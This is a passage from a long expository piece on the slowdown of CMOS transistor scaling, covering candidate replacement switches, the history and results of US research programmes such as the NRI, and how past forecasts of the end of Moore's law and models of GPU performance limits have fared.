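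CMOS also keeps improving while competing devices are in development. Suppose a laboratory switch uses a tenth of the energy of today's CMOS transistor and takes ten years to reach production. Under full Dennard scaling, with a new generation every two years, CMOS would have cut its own switching energy more than 150-fold in that time, and the new device would use about 15 times as much energy as CMOS. At the rate TSMC now claims, a 25 to 30% power saving about every three years, CMOS would improve only about threefold, and the new device would use about a third as much energy as CMOS. The slowdown of CMOS has therefore made it easier for a new device to overtake it than at any time since the 1970s.

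### New channels and new switches

Some candidates keep the MOSFET and change only its channel material, so the 60-millivolt-per-decade limit on the subthreshold slope still applies. Others change how the switch works.

| Candidate | What changes | 60-millivolt limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | Channel material | Applies |
| Two-dimensional materials | Channel material | Applies |
| Negative-capacitance gate | Gate insulator | Avoidable in theory |
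| Tunnel transistor | How electrons enter the channel | Does not apply |
| Spin-based logic | Magnetism stores the bit | Does not apply |
| Superconducting logic | Pulses of magnetic flux carry the bit | Does not apply, but the chip must be near absolute zero |

A carbon nanotube, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre across, can serve as a transistor's channel. The gate can control such a thin channel well, and electrons cross it with few collisions. But about one tube in three rolls up in a way that makes it metallic, so it conducts at any gate voltage. If a chip has ten billion transistors with six tubes each, and purification leaves one metallic tube in 10,000, six million tubes will never switch off. The tubes must also lie parallel, close together and evenly spaced. In 2019 a group at MIT used circuit layouts that tolerate some metallic tubes to build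 a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, far fewer than the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100.

Molybdenum disulphide and similar two-dimensional materials form sheets three atoms thick. Silicon that thin conducts poorly because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces, but these sheets are naturally smooth. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors in 2025. Manufacturers would still have to grow uniform sheets over whole wafers, attach metal contacts with low resistance and find an equally good material for p-channel transistors. The shorter gates these materials allow would do little to increase transistor density.

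Welser (2008), in *NIST & SRC Nanoelectronics Research Initiative*, expected new channel materials to bring only one-time gains. This is reasonable because the supply voltage would soon reach the same floor as in silicon.

**Negative-capacitance gates.** In an ordinary MOSFET at room temperature, the subthreshold slope is about

60 mV × (1 + C_s / C_ins)

where C_s is the capacitance of the silicon under the gate and C_ins that of the insulator. Both are positive, so the slope is always above 60 millivolts. In 2008 Sayeef Salahuddin and Supriyo Datta of Purdue University proposed adding a ferroelectric layer, a material with an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. If the layer sits partway between its two polarised states, the voltage across it falls as its charge rises, which makes C_ins negative. With C_s / C_ins at −0.3, the slope would be 42 millivolts.

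The rest of the transistor must stabilise this halfway state, or the polarisation flips all at once and the transistor turns on and off at different gate voltages. Many reported slopes below 60 millivolts came with this flaw or from slow measurements, in which trapped charge can also make the slope appear to be below 60 millivolts. In 2022, Salahuddin's group, by then at Berkeley, achieved a more practical result by using very thin layers of hafnium and zirconium oxide to raise a gate's capacitance without thinning the insulator. This improves the MOSFET but does not beat the 60-millivolt limit.

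In an n-channel tunnel transistor, the source has the opposite doping to a MOSFET's. Electrons enter the channel by tunnelling through the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have. The gate voltage shifts the channel's energy levels until empty ones line up with filled ones in the source. The band gap also blocks the high-energy electrons that leak over the barrier in a MOSFET, so the current can fall more steeply as the gate voltage changes. If 30 millivolts were enough to change the current tenfold, a 100,000-fold change would take 150 millivolts instead of 300. Halving the voltage would let each switch use a quarter of the energy.

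Few electrons tunnel through, so a tunnel transistor carries little current when on. Materials with narrow band gaps, such as indium arsenide next to gallium antimonide, carry more. But defects where the two materials meet let electrons cross the gap in steps, so current leaks when the transistor is off. Measured devices have generally beaten the 60-millivolt limit only at currents too low for fast logic. The 2016 industry roadmap still listed a possible switch to tunnel transistors after 2020, but no leading-edge manufacturer has scheduled one.

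**Spin-based logic.** Every electron has a property called spin, which makes it act as a tiny magnet. In a magnetic metal most of the spins align, so a very small magnet can store a bit as the direction of its magnetisation. In one design that Nikonov and Young describe, three magnetic inputs share a layer with an output, which takes the direction of the majority. Three such gates can add two bits and a carry, which takes about 28 transistors in ordinary CMOS. The magnets also keep their state without power. However, a magnet takes about 100 picoseconds to flip, compared with about a quarter of a picosecond for a fast transistor in the same study, and converting between magnetic and electrical signals takes additional time and energy. Foundries now sell magnetic memory, where these weaknesses matter less, but not magnetic logic.

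**Superconducting logic.** A superconductor carries current without resistance below a certain temperature. Two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier form a Josephson junction, which passes a small current with no voltage and switches when the current exceeds a threshold. A junction with a threshold of 0.1 milliamps uses about 0.2 attojoules per switch, compared with about 48 for a transistor in an H100, including its wires. But the usual circuits work at about 4 kelvin, where a large refrigerator needs some 400 watts to remove one watt of heat, which raises the total to about 80 attojoules per switch. More recent circuits use less energy, but junctions are still much larger than transistors, and engineers lack a dense memory that works at that temperature. Josephson junctions are also used in quantum computers, which need extreme cold anyway.

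### The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative

The industry began to organise its own search in the early 2000s. In 2001 its roadmap gained a chapter on experimental devices, and the 2003 edition concluded that none of the candidates was viable. Zhirnov and colleagues had just argued that no switch based on charge could improve much on CMOS. Researchers at Intel, IBM and the SRC therefore looked for switches that represent a bit by something other than charge.

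Khan found two proposals for funding the search for a replacement. In January 2004 Paolo Gargini of Intel suggested an institute with a budget of about $600 million a year, mostly public money, staffed by industry researchers and visiting academics. In June the board of the industry's American trade association instead approved the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), a much smaller programme of university research under the SRC. Six companies joined in March 2005 and research started in January 2006. The NRI's mission was to demonstrate devices that could replace the CMOS transistor "in the 2020 timeframe".

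In 2008 the NRI's member companies paid $5 million a year, the federal standards agency NIST paid $2.75 million, and state governments paid about $15 million, according to the presentation by Jeff Welser, the programme's director. Khan puts the average over the programme's life at about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's budget even before adjusting for inflation. The NRI divided this money among more than 30 universities. SEMATECH had the easier task, because it improved machines that already worked.

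University researchers at first doubted that chipmakers wanted anything radical. Welser told Khan that the NRI asked for something other than a field-effect transistor (FET), but "everything they showed us was an FET". The companies lent researchers to the university centres, and the centre in Texas ran workshops to teach physicists how a CMOS transistor works and what a new device would have to do.

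### Thirteen devices on the same circuits

Each centre initially estimated the performance of its own devices, and industry members told Khan that these figures were unreliable. In 2009 the NRI set up a common benchmark under its Notre Dame centre and Kerry Bernstein of IBM. Research teams had to show how they would build specific circuits, such as an adder, from their device. Bernstein and colleagues published the first comparison in 2010, but the teams had assumed very different operating conditions.

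Nikonov and Young redid the calculation with one set of equations and published their code. They compared 13 candidates with two versions of CMOS at the dimensions the roadmap projected for 2018. The test circuits were an inverter driving four others, a two-input logic gate and a 32-bit adder. The table gives some of the adder results, with throughput in thousands of trillions of additions per second per square centimetre.

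| Device | Area (µm²) | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Throughput, no power limit | Throughput at 10 W/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast CMOS | 63 | 84 | 2.48 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Tunnel transistor, two materials | 84 | 138 | 0.59 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Tunnel transistor, graphene ribbon | 84 | 331 | 0.23 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Transistor with magnetic source and drain | 63 | 282 | 3.20 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Spin-wave logic | 2.1 | 12,084 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
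| Nanomagnetic logic | 1.0 | 38,400 | 1.24 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With power limited to 10 watts per square centimetre, only the tunnel transistor made of two materials outperformed fast CMOS. Its adder was 1.6 times slower than the CMOS adder but used less than a quarter of the energy, so it could run at full speed within the power limit, while the CMOS adder had to slow down. The spin-based adders took up far less space but were over 100 times slower.

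The ranking depends on the power limit, which Nikonov and Young admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Without a limit, fast CMOS does more than twice as many additions as the tunnel transistor. The two perform equally at a limit of about 21 watts per square centimetre, so a designer who can remove more heat than that would choose CMOS for speed and the tunnel transistor only to save electricity.

The figures also favoured the new devices. Nikonov and Young assumed that each would work as its inventors intended, left out leakage and did not expect their estimates to be accurate within a factor of two. One candidate depended on electrons and holes pairing up in two layers of graphene. Theorists' estimates of the temperature at which this would happen ranged from above room temperature to far below 1 kelvin. The tunnel transistor's parameters came from simulations that did not include the defects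 described above.

Nikonov and Young updated the benchmark in 2015 and found that the wires between devices accounted for most of the delay and energy, so a better switch alone would improve a circuit less than the switch's own figures suggested. The benchmark also weakened the case for the NRI's founding idea of finding an alternative to charge, because the only candidate that beat CMOS was a transistor that moves charge.

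### What the NRI produced

In his 2008 slides, Welser wrote "No new device yet". The plan was to fund many ideas until 2010 and then develop two or three of them. In 2011 the NRI asked its centres to narrow their work, and the Albany centre cut its device concepts from four to two. A second phase with NIST extended the search from the basic switch to new circuit designs, including devices that combine logic with memory.

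By March 2017 the programme had supported 330 faculty members and 700 students, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Highlights from the Nanoelectronics for 2020 and Beyond (Nanoelectronics) NSI* (2017). They had produced 3,362 publications and 62 patent applications, but no replacement for the CMOS transistor, and none had emerged by the end of 2020. Welser had already said in his 2011 *Testimony before the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology* that the research was unlikely to become part of a commercial product for ten years or more.

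The benchmarks still helped researchers drop weak ideas without spending much on them. Several candidates from the roadmap's 2001 chapter, including single-electron transistors, were no longer listed by 2011. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) instead rated devices such as magnetic logic gates, spin transistors and tiny mechanical switches.

The NRI's successor, nCORE, had a budget of more than $60 million and wider aims. In its *Call for Research in Nanoelectronics Computing Research (nCORE)*, SRC asked for research on materials, devices and wiring for computing beyond conventional CMOS, without requiring a direct replacement for the transistor.

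### STARnet, DARPA and the programmes that followed

DARPA had started earlier with its ULTRA programme, which ran through the 1990s and aimed for room-temperature systems that would run 10 to 100 times faster than existing ones and use less than a fiftieth of the power. Separate programmes on spin, molecular electronics and steep-slope transistors followed. By Khan's figures, DARPA's spending on alternatives to silicon reached $80 million in 2005–2006. From 2012, most of DARPA's remaining spending on new switches went through STARnet, a joint programme with the SRC.

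STARnet was larger than the NRI, with a budget of $194 million over five years for six university centres (Gilroy, *Notre Dame to be part of $194-million university research center network*). It took over some NRI projects, but only part of its work concerned new switches.

Its successor, JUMP, began in 2018 with about $200 million over five years. DARPA paid about 40% and companies including Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid the rest, according to DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018). Only one of its six centres worked mainly on devices and their integration. The others covered subjects such as brain-inspired computing, memory and wireless communication. The current programme, JUMP 2.0, started in January 2023 with seven centres. NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology laboratories, puts JUMP 2.0's funding at $230 million.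 One centre, at Cornell, works on energy-efficient devices, and an equal share of the funding would give it about $33 million.

Governments and companies still fund university chip research, but only a small part of that money now goes toward a direct replacement for the transistor. Industry laboratories have also concentrated on the MOSFET. When Intel described its longer-range research in June 2026, the new logic transistor on its list was the CFET, which stacks two MOSFETs.

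### Whether money or physics was the constraint

One earlier project failed despite powerful backers. In 1958 engineers at Westinghouse proposed "molecular electronics" to the US Air Force. They wanted to grow a single block of semiconductor that did the work of a whole circuit, so that nobody would have to wire separate transistors together. The idea required controlling the material at the atomic level, and more money could not have helped much because the necessary science did not exist. During the 1960s the programme turned to ordinary integrated circuits.

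The physics behind IBM's superconducting computer was sound. The company worked on Josephson-junction logic through the 1970s, with far more engineers than a university programme could employ. IBM cancelled the machine in 1983 because manufacturing and memory problems had delayed it while silicon chips kept improving. If silicon had been improving as slowly as it does today, IBM might have had time to finish, although the machine would still have needed refrigeration.

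The NRI was much smaller than the institute Gargini had wanted, and its small budget limited how many ideas researchers could test and how quickly. A larger programme could have built more prototypes instead of relying on estimates. But the NRI's own benchmark found no candidate that was clearly ready for large-scale development, so physics was probably the main constraint on finding a device.

The history of the transistor suggests that extra money for finding a new switch may help most in broad research into materials, rather than in a programme with a target date. A chart in Welser's slides puts the cost of the Bell Labs solid-state physics programme, which produced the transistor, at $20 million in 2004 dollars, about what the NRI spent in one year. But Bell Labs could build on wartime research on semiconductors for radar, which the chart puts at $5 billion.

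### Whether a laboratory device needs ten years

John Shalf told Berkeley Lab (2019) that moving from a laboratory demonstration to a product takes about ten years. Since no clear replacement for CMOS had appeared in the laboratory, he concluded that the industry was already ten years too late.

Past cases support a long delay, but the length depends on what counts as the first demonstration:

- Four American companies were selling transistors by 1951, only four years after Bell Labs invented them.
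- Intel's high-k insulators took about ten years of development.
- Hitachi researchers built a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, 22 years before Intel's FinFETs reached production.
- Toshiba researchers described a transistor with its gate all around the channel in 1988, 34 years before Samsung produced one at its "3 nm" node.

Ten years is therefore a fair estimate for a device that already works well and suits existing factories, but too short for one that is only a proof of principle. The estimate is also based on successes. Nanotube transistors date from 1998 and are still not used in mass-produced processors. The first transistors reached the market quickly because they replaced vacuum tubes in simple products such as hearing aids and did not have to match billions of cheap, reliable devices on a chip.

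A new switch would probably take longer to reach production than a new kind of MOSFET, because it requires more changes. Even with Shalf's figure, a convincing device shown in 2026 would not reach production until about 2036, several years after imec expects gate spacing to stop shrinking. The NRI's schedule was tight by this estimate, because replacing CMOS by 2020 required a good laboratory device by 2010.

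### The case for a portfolio of public investments

*Semiconductors after Moore's Law* (Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2023), an economic study from MIT, argues that governments should fund many candidate devices at once. The researchers estimated how much past improvements in chips had raised US productivity, and how much buyers paid for speed, density and energy efficiency. They then applied these estimates to the performance projected for each new device in the IEEE's 2022 roadmap.

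They estimate that one year of improvement in semiconductors and hardware design is worth $600 billion to $1 trillion to society, because the productivity gain is permanent. A 100-fold improvement in speed would be worth more than $1 trillion, and the same improvement in energy efficiency about $400 billion. They recommend spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on each promising early-stage technology. They also consider a $10 billion late-stage investment worthwhile even if the chance of success is 10% or less, since a 10% chance of a $1 trillion gain has an expected value of $100 billion, ten times the cost.

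The estimated size of the payoff is the weak point of the argument. The economic estimates draw on past data, but the new devices' performance and chances of success are projections and assumptions. The best device in Nikonov and Young's benchmark used about a quarter of the energy of CMOS, far short of a 100-fold improvement, and was slower. A long wait also reduces the payoff's present value. At a 5% discount rate, $1 trillion in 15 years is worth about $480 billion today.

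Funding several candidates helps more if they fail for different reasons. If five technologies each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If all five depend on solving the same problem, such as the energy lost in wires, that chance stays close to 10%. A good portfolio would therefore combine research on wiring and memory with new switches that work on different physical principles.

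Early-stage research is easier to justify because a smaller benefit would cover its cost. At $20 million a year, 12 years of the NRI cost about $240 million. If a replacement for CMOS has a present value of $480 billion, that spending would break even by raising the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. A $10 billion development programme is harder to justify until some device has outperformed CMOS in a working circuit.

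## Earlier forecasts of the end and how they fared

The industry searched for a new switch because its 2001 roadmap forecast that CMOS scaling "as it is known today" would end by 2016. Engineers had been predicting an end of some kind since before Moore published his law, and Khan compares them to Chicken Little, who keeps warning that the sky is falling.

Most of these forecasters were insiders. In *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), Wallmark and Marcus of the electronics company RCA calculated how small any working device could be. Hoeneisen and Mead of the California Institute of Technology did the same for the MOSFET in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), and Robert Keyes of IBM reviewed the field in *Physical limits in digital electronics* (1975). Paul Packan of Intel listed three obstacles to smaller transistors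 in the journal Science in 1999. Robert Colwell ran the DARPA office responsible for chip research when he gave the talk *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law* (2013). John Shalf of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (2020).

| Forecast | What would stop | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | Devices shrinking below about 10 µm | "Not too distant" | Channels were about 4 µm long by 1972; gates are now about 0.02 µm |
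| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | MOS density, at 10–100 million transistors per cm² | Within a decade | Chips passed 100 million in about 2006; the densest logic now has about 30 billion |
| Keyes, 1969 | Circuit speed, at about ten times the level of the day | No year | Transistors became about 11 times faster between 1986 and 2003 alone |
| Packan, 1999 | Shrinking of the existing silicon transistor | No year | The gate insulator stopped thinning within a few years; new materials kept density rising |
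| 2001 roadmap | CMOS scaling as then known, at a 9 nm channel | 2016 | The old design left the leading edge by 2011; production gates never reached 9 nm |
| Colwell, 2013 | Doubling of density every two years | 2020–2022 | The doubling ended at about that time; slower growth continues |
| 2015 roadmap | Shrinking of the gate | 2021 | Gates stopped shrinking earlier, at about twice the expected length; density still rises |
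| Shalf, 2020 | Moore's law, which would flatten | 2025 | Density grows 5–7% a year; cost per transistor is roughly flat |

### Limits calculated for one kind of transistor

Wallmark and Marcus considered a computer with 100,000 components that should run for a month between failures. They concluded that each device had to be a cube about 10 micrometres on a side, only two to five times smaller than the working part of many devices already in use. Smaller devices would fail because they would contain too few impurity atoms to average out, because manufacturers could not print finer patterns, or because of heat or cosmic rays. Khan notes that forecasters then commonly assumed factories could never make anything smaller than a micrometre.

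Wallmark and Marcus also assumed that a single failed device stops the machine, as the word "nonredundant" in their title indicates. They suggested redundancy as a way around the limit, and memory chips now use it. These chips have spare rows of cells to replace faulty ones, and many systems store extra bits so that they can correct an error.

Hoeneisen and Mead worked out a minimum transistor from a chain of conditions:

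1. The gate insulator breaks down in too strong an electric field. They allowed 3 million volts per centimetre, about half the field at which damage begins.
2. More heavily doped silicon needs a stronger field to switch on, so the limit on the field also limits the doping.
3. The doping and the voltage set the thickness of the depletion regions around the source and drain.
4. The channel has to be about two depletion regions long. In a shorter one the two regions meet, and current flows whatever the gate does.

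At 2 volts, they calculated a depletion region of 0.12 micrometres and a channel of 0.24. Lowering the voltage would allow a shorter channel but require a thinner insulator, and below 5 nanometres they expected too many electrons to tunnel through. That set a minimum supply of 0.7 volts and a channel of about 0.15 micrometres. They wrote that chips would reach the limit within a decade if growth continued at the same rate.

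Thirty years later, transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70-nanometre gates, half the predicted minimum length. Their insulators were much thinner than 5 nanometres because designers accepted leakage that Hoeneisen and Mead had ruled out. The density limit lasted somewhat longer. The Cell processor, one of the Computer History Museum's examples of chips made by 2006, had 234 million transistors on a little over two square centimetres, close to the top of the forecast range.

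Their forecast of clock speed, 10 to 30 megahertz, was far too low. It assumed, among other things, that one narrow aluminium wire would supply a thousand inverters. But their analysis of heat was good. A chip densely packed with ordinary 2-volt circuits, which draw current even when nothing switches, would give off about 2,000 watts per square centimetre. Circuits that draw current only when switching, as CMOS circuits do, would give off 0.7 watts at 10 megahertz. The industry moved to CMOS in the following decade for essentially this reason.

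Hoeneisen and Mead stressed that their limits applied only to MOS circuits "as we know them today", with flat silicon transistors and silicon dioxide insulators. Later estimates had similar conditions, which readers easily overlooked. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, drawing on work by the engineer James Meindl, put the minimum channel length at about 100 nanometres for a flat transistor with uniform doping and a 3-nanometre insulator. In 2001, according to SpaceNews, Meindl described a transistor with a 10-nanometre channel, gates on two sides, a 1-nanometre insulator and silicon only 3 nanometres thick. The change in design accounts for the tenfold difference.

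Keyes also reasoned from the technology of the day. According to Khan, he estimated in 1969 that speed could increase only about tenfold before going further required "radical deviations" from existing methods. Transistors passed that point without a radical change of principle. Keyes's 1975 review examined how hard it would be to remove heat from ever smaller circuits, and about 30 years later heat did stop clock speeds from rising.

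### Obstacles that turned out to be real

Packan's three obstacles came from the industry's 1998 roadmap, which listed no known solution for any of them. Electrons would tunnel through the gate insulator, dopant atoms would clump together and stop supplying charge, and the remaining dopants would be too few and too unevenly spread. Khan notes that Keyes had reviewed the same limits in 1975. Gordon Moore gave a similar warning two years before Packan, telling an Intel conference that the finite size of atoms would limit shrinking (Kanellos, 1997, *Moore says Moore's Law to hit wall*).

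The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) turned Packan's article into a forecast that transistors would soon be too small to work, while noting that the claim was not new. Packan was right about the obstacles. *Solutions to CMOS scaling limits are appearing, conference hears* (Lammers, 2000) put the limit of CMOS at an insulator 1.5 nanometres thick and the lowest usable voltage. Silicon dioxide stopped thinning at about that point, and the supply voltage stalled soon afterwards. The obstacles ended one way of making transistors, and the industry needed about a decade of work on new materials and shapes to continue scaling.

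The 2001 roadmap is hard to score. It said that scaling of CMOS "as it is known today" would end at the "22 nm" node, with a channel 9 nanometres long. Intel reached a node of that name in 2011, five years earlier than forecast, and by then had given up both the silicon dioxide insulator and the flat transistor. In that sense the forecast came true ahead of time. But CMOS scaling continued past that node, Intel's gates there were 26 nanometres long, and production gates have never come close to 9.

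### Forecasts that expected too much

Other forecasts simply extended a trend. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) reported that the smallest feature on a commercial chip had shrunk by about 13% a year since 1958, and projected that it would reach 0.1 micrometres around 2000. Khan's history includes several more projections, from the SRC and the industry's roadmaps.

| Year made | Projection | Due | Actual |
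|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.25 µm lines | 1994 | About 1997 |
| 1988 | 0.1 µm features | About 2000 | About 2003 |
| 1989 | Processors at 200 MHz | 2001 | 2 GHz in 2001 |
| 1991 | 0.12 µm process | 2000 | 0.13 µm in about 2001 |
| 2003 | Processors at 53.2 GHz | 2018 | Up to about 5 GHz |

The size projections were a few years early, while the clock speed projections were off by a factor of ten. The SRC's 1989 projection of clock speed was too low because the SRC did not foresee how far designers would go in splitting instructions into short steps. The 2003 roadmap's was too high because it assumed that clock speeds would keep rising just when that method reached its limit.

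The 2003 forecast required clock speeds to rise faster than Dennard scaling alone could deliver, although it looked cautious when it was made. It started from 2.98 gigahertz and implied growth of 21% a year, well below the 37% that processors had managed since 1986. Over 15 years, that growth would have made clocks about 18 times as fast. Perfect Dennard scaling over the same period, about five three-year generations, would have made transistors only 5.4 times as fast, so processor design would have had to supply the other factor of 3.3. If the supply voltage had stayed constant, power density would have risen nearly 100-fold, a factor of 18 from the faster clock multiplied by 5.4 from packing the transistors more closely. Intel abandoned its fastest planned processor within months of the forecast. Low End Mac describes a later 20-core Intel server chip that ran at 2 gigahertz and could briefly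 reach 3.7.

According to Markov, the industry's initial consensus was that processors would reach 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre node, but they ran at 3 to 4. He blames the habit of assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. The 2003 roadmap also predicted "a complete technological revolution" in devices towards the end of the following decade, which did not happen.

Khan compared successive roadmaps with actual processors and found that gates had shrunk faster than every edition projected, while clock speed and chip size had levelled off much sooner. Gates shrank faster partly because each processor maker wanted shorter gates than its rivals. Clock speed depended on voltage and heat, which no maker could improve by working faster.

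### The forecasts of 2013 to 2020

Merritt (2013) reported in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* that Colwell chose 2020 as the earliest date for the end of the two-year doubling, at the "7 nm" node, and would accept 2022. 3D InCites quotes his reason: "When Moore's Law ends, it will be economics that stops it, not physics." But according to Computerworld, he also told the audience that physics ruled out going as far as 1 nanometre.

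Colwell was about right on the rate. TSMC's "5 nm" process of 2020, for which the company claimed 1.8 times the logic density of "7 nm", was the last to come near doubling density in two years. Intel had fallen behind earlier. ACM Queue's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2020) criticized the company for not shrinking its transistors since 2014, which was slightly unfair because Intel's late "10 nm" process had begun to ship in 2019. Colwell's economic reasoning also holds up, since the cost of a transistor no longer falls reliably from one node to the next. He was wrong if, as some reports of the talk suggest, he meant that nobody would go past "5 nm".

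Colwell's forecast, as Merritt described it, was about the number of transistors on the same piece of silicon, so growth in transistors per chip doesn't settle whether it was right. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) cites chips with some 100 billion transistors as evidence that the exponential growth has lasted, but a larger chip can hold more transistors without any improvement in density.

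The 2015 roadmap, published in July 2016, forecast that gates would shrink to about 10 nanometres by 2021 and then stop shrinking. The 2013 edition had put the end of shrinking a decade later. Gates stopped shrinking at about 20 nanometres, but transistor density kept rising. Shalf reads the roadmap's chart as a forecast of "no improvements beyond 2021", which overstates it, because the chart plots only gate length.

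Shalf forecast that Moore's law would flatten by 2025, as critical features shrank to a dozen silicon atoms or fewer, about 6 nanometres. The silicon sheets in today's gate-all-around transistors are about that thin, although the gates are still some 40 atoms long. Whether the forecast was right depends on what was supposed to flatten. Shalf defines Moore's law as a doubling of performance and functionality about every two years within a fixed cost, power and area, and progress had already fallen short of that before 2025. But he also marked 2025 as the end of improvements from lithography, and TSMC has since put a denser process into production and scheduled others through 2029.

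Len Jelinek's forecast that the cost of tools would prevent volume production below about 18 nanometres was wrong. The white paper's forecast that contacts could not shrink further after about 2024 was too early, since gate spacing is still shrinking slowly.

### Why the roadmap closed

Some writers treat the closing of the international roadmap after its 2015 edition as a sign that the industry had accepted the end of scaling. Shalf says the organisation projected no improvements beyond 2021 and then disbanded, "having no further purpose". Khan instead attributes the closing to consolidation and the firms' diverging goals.

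The dates fit Khan's account. SEMATECH and the SRC withdrew their support after the 2013 edition, which still projected that gates would shrink for many more years, so the forecast of a stop in 2021 cannot have caused this. The IEEE also took over the work, and its 2020 edition projected higher density through 2034. The closing of the old roadmap is therefore evidence about cooperation between chipmakers, but only weak evidence about how far transistors can shrink.

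### What failed alarms prove about new ones

The long list of failed alarms has made many people sceptical of new ones. Khan describes optimists who trust engineers to find a way round any limit because they always have. The record partly supports them. Chipmakers beat every minimum size that forecasters calculated before 2000, usually because the forecasters had assumed that some feature of the design was fixed, when engineers were free to change it and had a strong financial reason to do so. Chip History Center's *When the death of Moore's Law*, which reviews the warnings of the 1990s, says that none of the problems became "the dreaded showstopper". Commentators at the time took the $1.1 billion price of a new Intel factory as a sign that barriers were close. A leading-edge factory now costs at least 20 times as much.

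But past false alarms are weak evidence that the next one will be false. Transistors are made of atoms, so shrinking has to end at some point. If engineers predict the end every five years until it comes, every prediction but the last will be false, however good the forecasters are. The number of false alarms shows how long shrinking has lasted, but not how much longer it will continue. The forecasts also look worse when readers judge them against a quantity they didn't predict. Colwell's forecast of the doubling rate and the 2015 roadmap's forecast of gate length both did well, partly because they looked only six or seven years ahead, which is easier than making open-ended predictions like those of the 1960s.

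Khan replies to the sceptics that some alarms identified real limits that arrived later. His best evidence is the 1994 roadmap. Its section headed "Needs Not Addressed" noted that the subthreshold slope would stop the supply voltage from falling, and warned that the industry was not doing enough to understand the practical limits of scaling. The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject. Within a decade of the warning, the voltage had stalled and chipmakers had to abandon their plans for faster clocks.

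The limits that arrived did not have the consequences that forecasters usually predicted. Dennard scaling ended, but density kept growing for years, as Khan acknowledges when he writes that the limits applied to "CMOS as we know it". In 2017 he warned that this time the danger was real. Transistors have since become denser at every new node, but much more slowly than before and with little or no reduction in cost, so his warning has held up better on cost than on density.

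Readers can judge a new forecast of the end of scaling by asking whether engineers can change the assumption behind it. Forecasters in the early 1960s thought that factories could not print lines finer than a micrometre, and factories now print lines about 13 nanometres wide. By contrast, no manufacturer has yet mass-produced a processor with transistors that beat the subthreshold slope limit of 60 millivolts per decade.

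## What forecasts of a near-halt rest on

Some forecasts of a near-halt in chip progress are still unresolved, with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2040s. Forecasters differ on what they expect to stop, but a reasonable threshold for a near-halt is growth below 5% a year, at which a quantity takes more than 14 years to double. By that standard, two of the four measures of progress have nearly halted already.

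| Measure | Pace | Below 5% a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor size (spacing between gates) | Shrinks about 2.5% a year to 2030, then not at all until after 2035, in imec's plan | Yes |
| Transistor density | Grows 5–7% a year, by TSMC's claims | Just above |
| Cost per transistor | Roughly flat | Yes |
| Computing performance of AI chips | Grows 36% a year per chip, 40% per watt and 49% per dollar | No |

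The performance figures describe AI chips, which get the newest designs and processes. Speed per chip doubles every 2.3 years, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and the energy figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI, the research group behind both analyses, estimates that a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Those two end points imply growth of about 40% a year, while the fitted trend gives 49% (plausible range 36 to 66%). Bit-operations weight each operation by the length of the numbers involved, so a chip does not score higher merely by working with shorter numbers.

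### The argument

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* makes the case for AI hardware. The speed of graphics processors has doubled about every two years, mainly because transistors shrank and cores multiplied, and physics limits how small a transistor can get. In full, the argument runs:

1. Transistor dimensions reach a floor.
2. No new kind of switch is ready to take over.
3. Stacking and better packaging add only a limited amount.
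4. Specialised chips and better software bring gains that designers can collect only once.
5. Computing per dollar and per watt therefore almost stops improving.

Forecasts of a near-halt in computing progress rest on well-supported claims about transistors. They also depend on how much of the recent progress came from transistors.

### A ceiling for graphics processors

The most explicit model is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2022. A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small cores that calculate in parallel. The model has four steps:

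1. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted their speed to two features, the number of cores and the process size (the number in the node's name). The result was log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size), with speed in 32-bit operations per second and size in nanometres. It accounts for 95% of the variation.
2. They extended the past trends, in which the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.
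3. They stopped the shrinking at a floor. Each run of the model draws a floor at random. The median is 1.5 nanometres, and most draws fall between 0.7 and 3.
4. After that, designers can add cores only by giving each one fewer transistors. This ends at a minimum that is also random, with a median of about 1.35 million transistors per core. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000.

Over 1,000 runs, the median date was 2030 for the end of transistor shrinking and 2033 for the end of all improvement. The predicted final speed was between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second, roughly 1.5 to 15 times that of Nvidia's H100.

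The model's weak point is that it treats node names as lengths. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu call process size "a made-up term", but kept it because it had closely tracked the smallest real dimension in their data. That no longer works for a forecast, because node names are now far smaller than the spacing between gates. TSMC's A14 process, nominally 1.4 nanometres, will pass below the model's median floor in 2028, although imec expects gates of that generation to sit 45 nanometres apart. The floor is therefore not a physical limit, and if density growth does fade around 2030, it will be for a different reason than the one the model gives.

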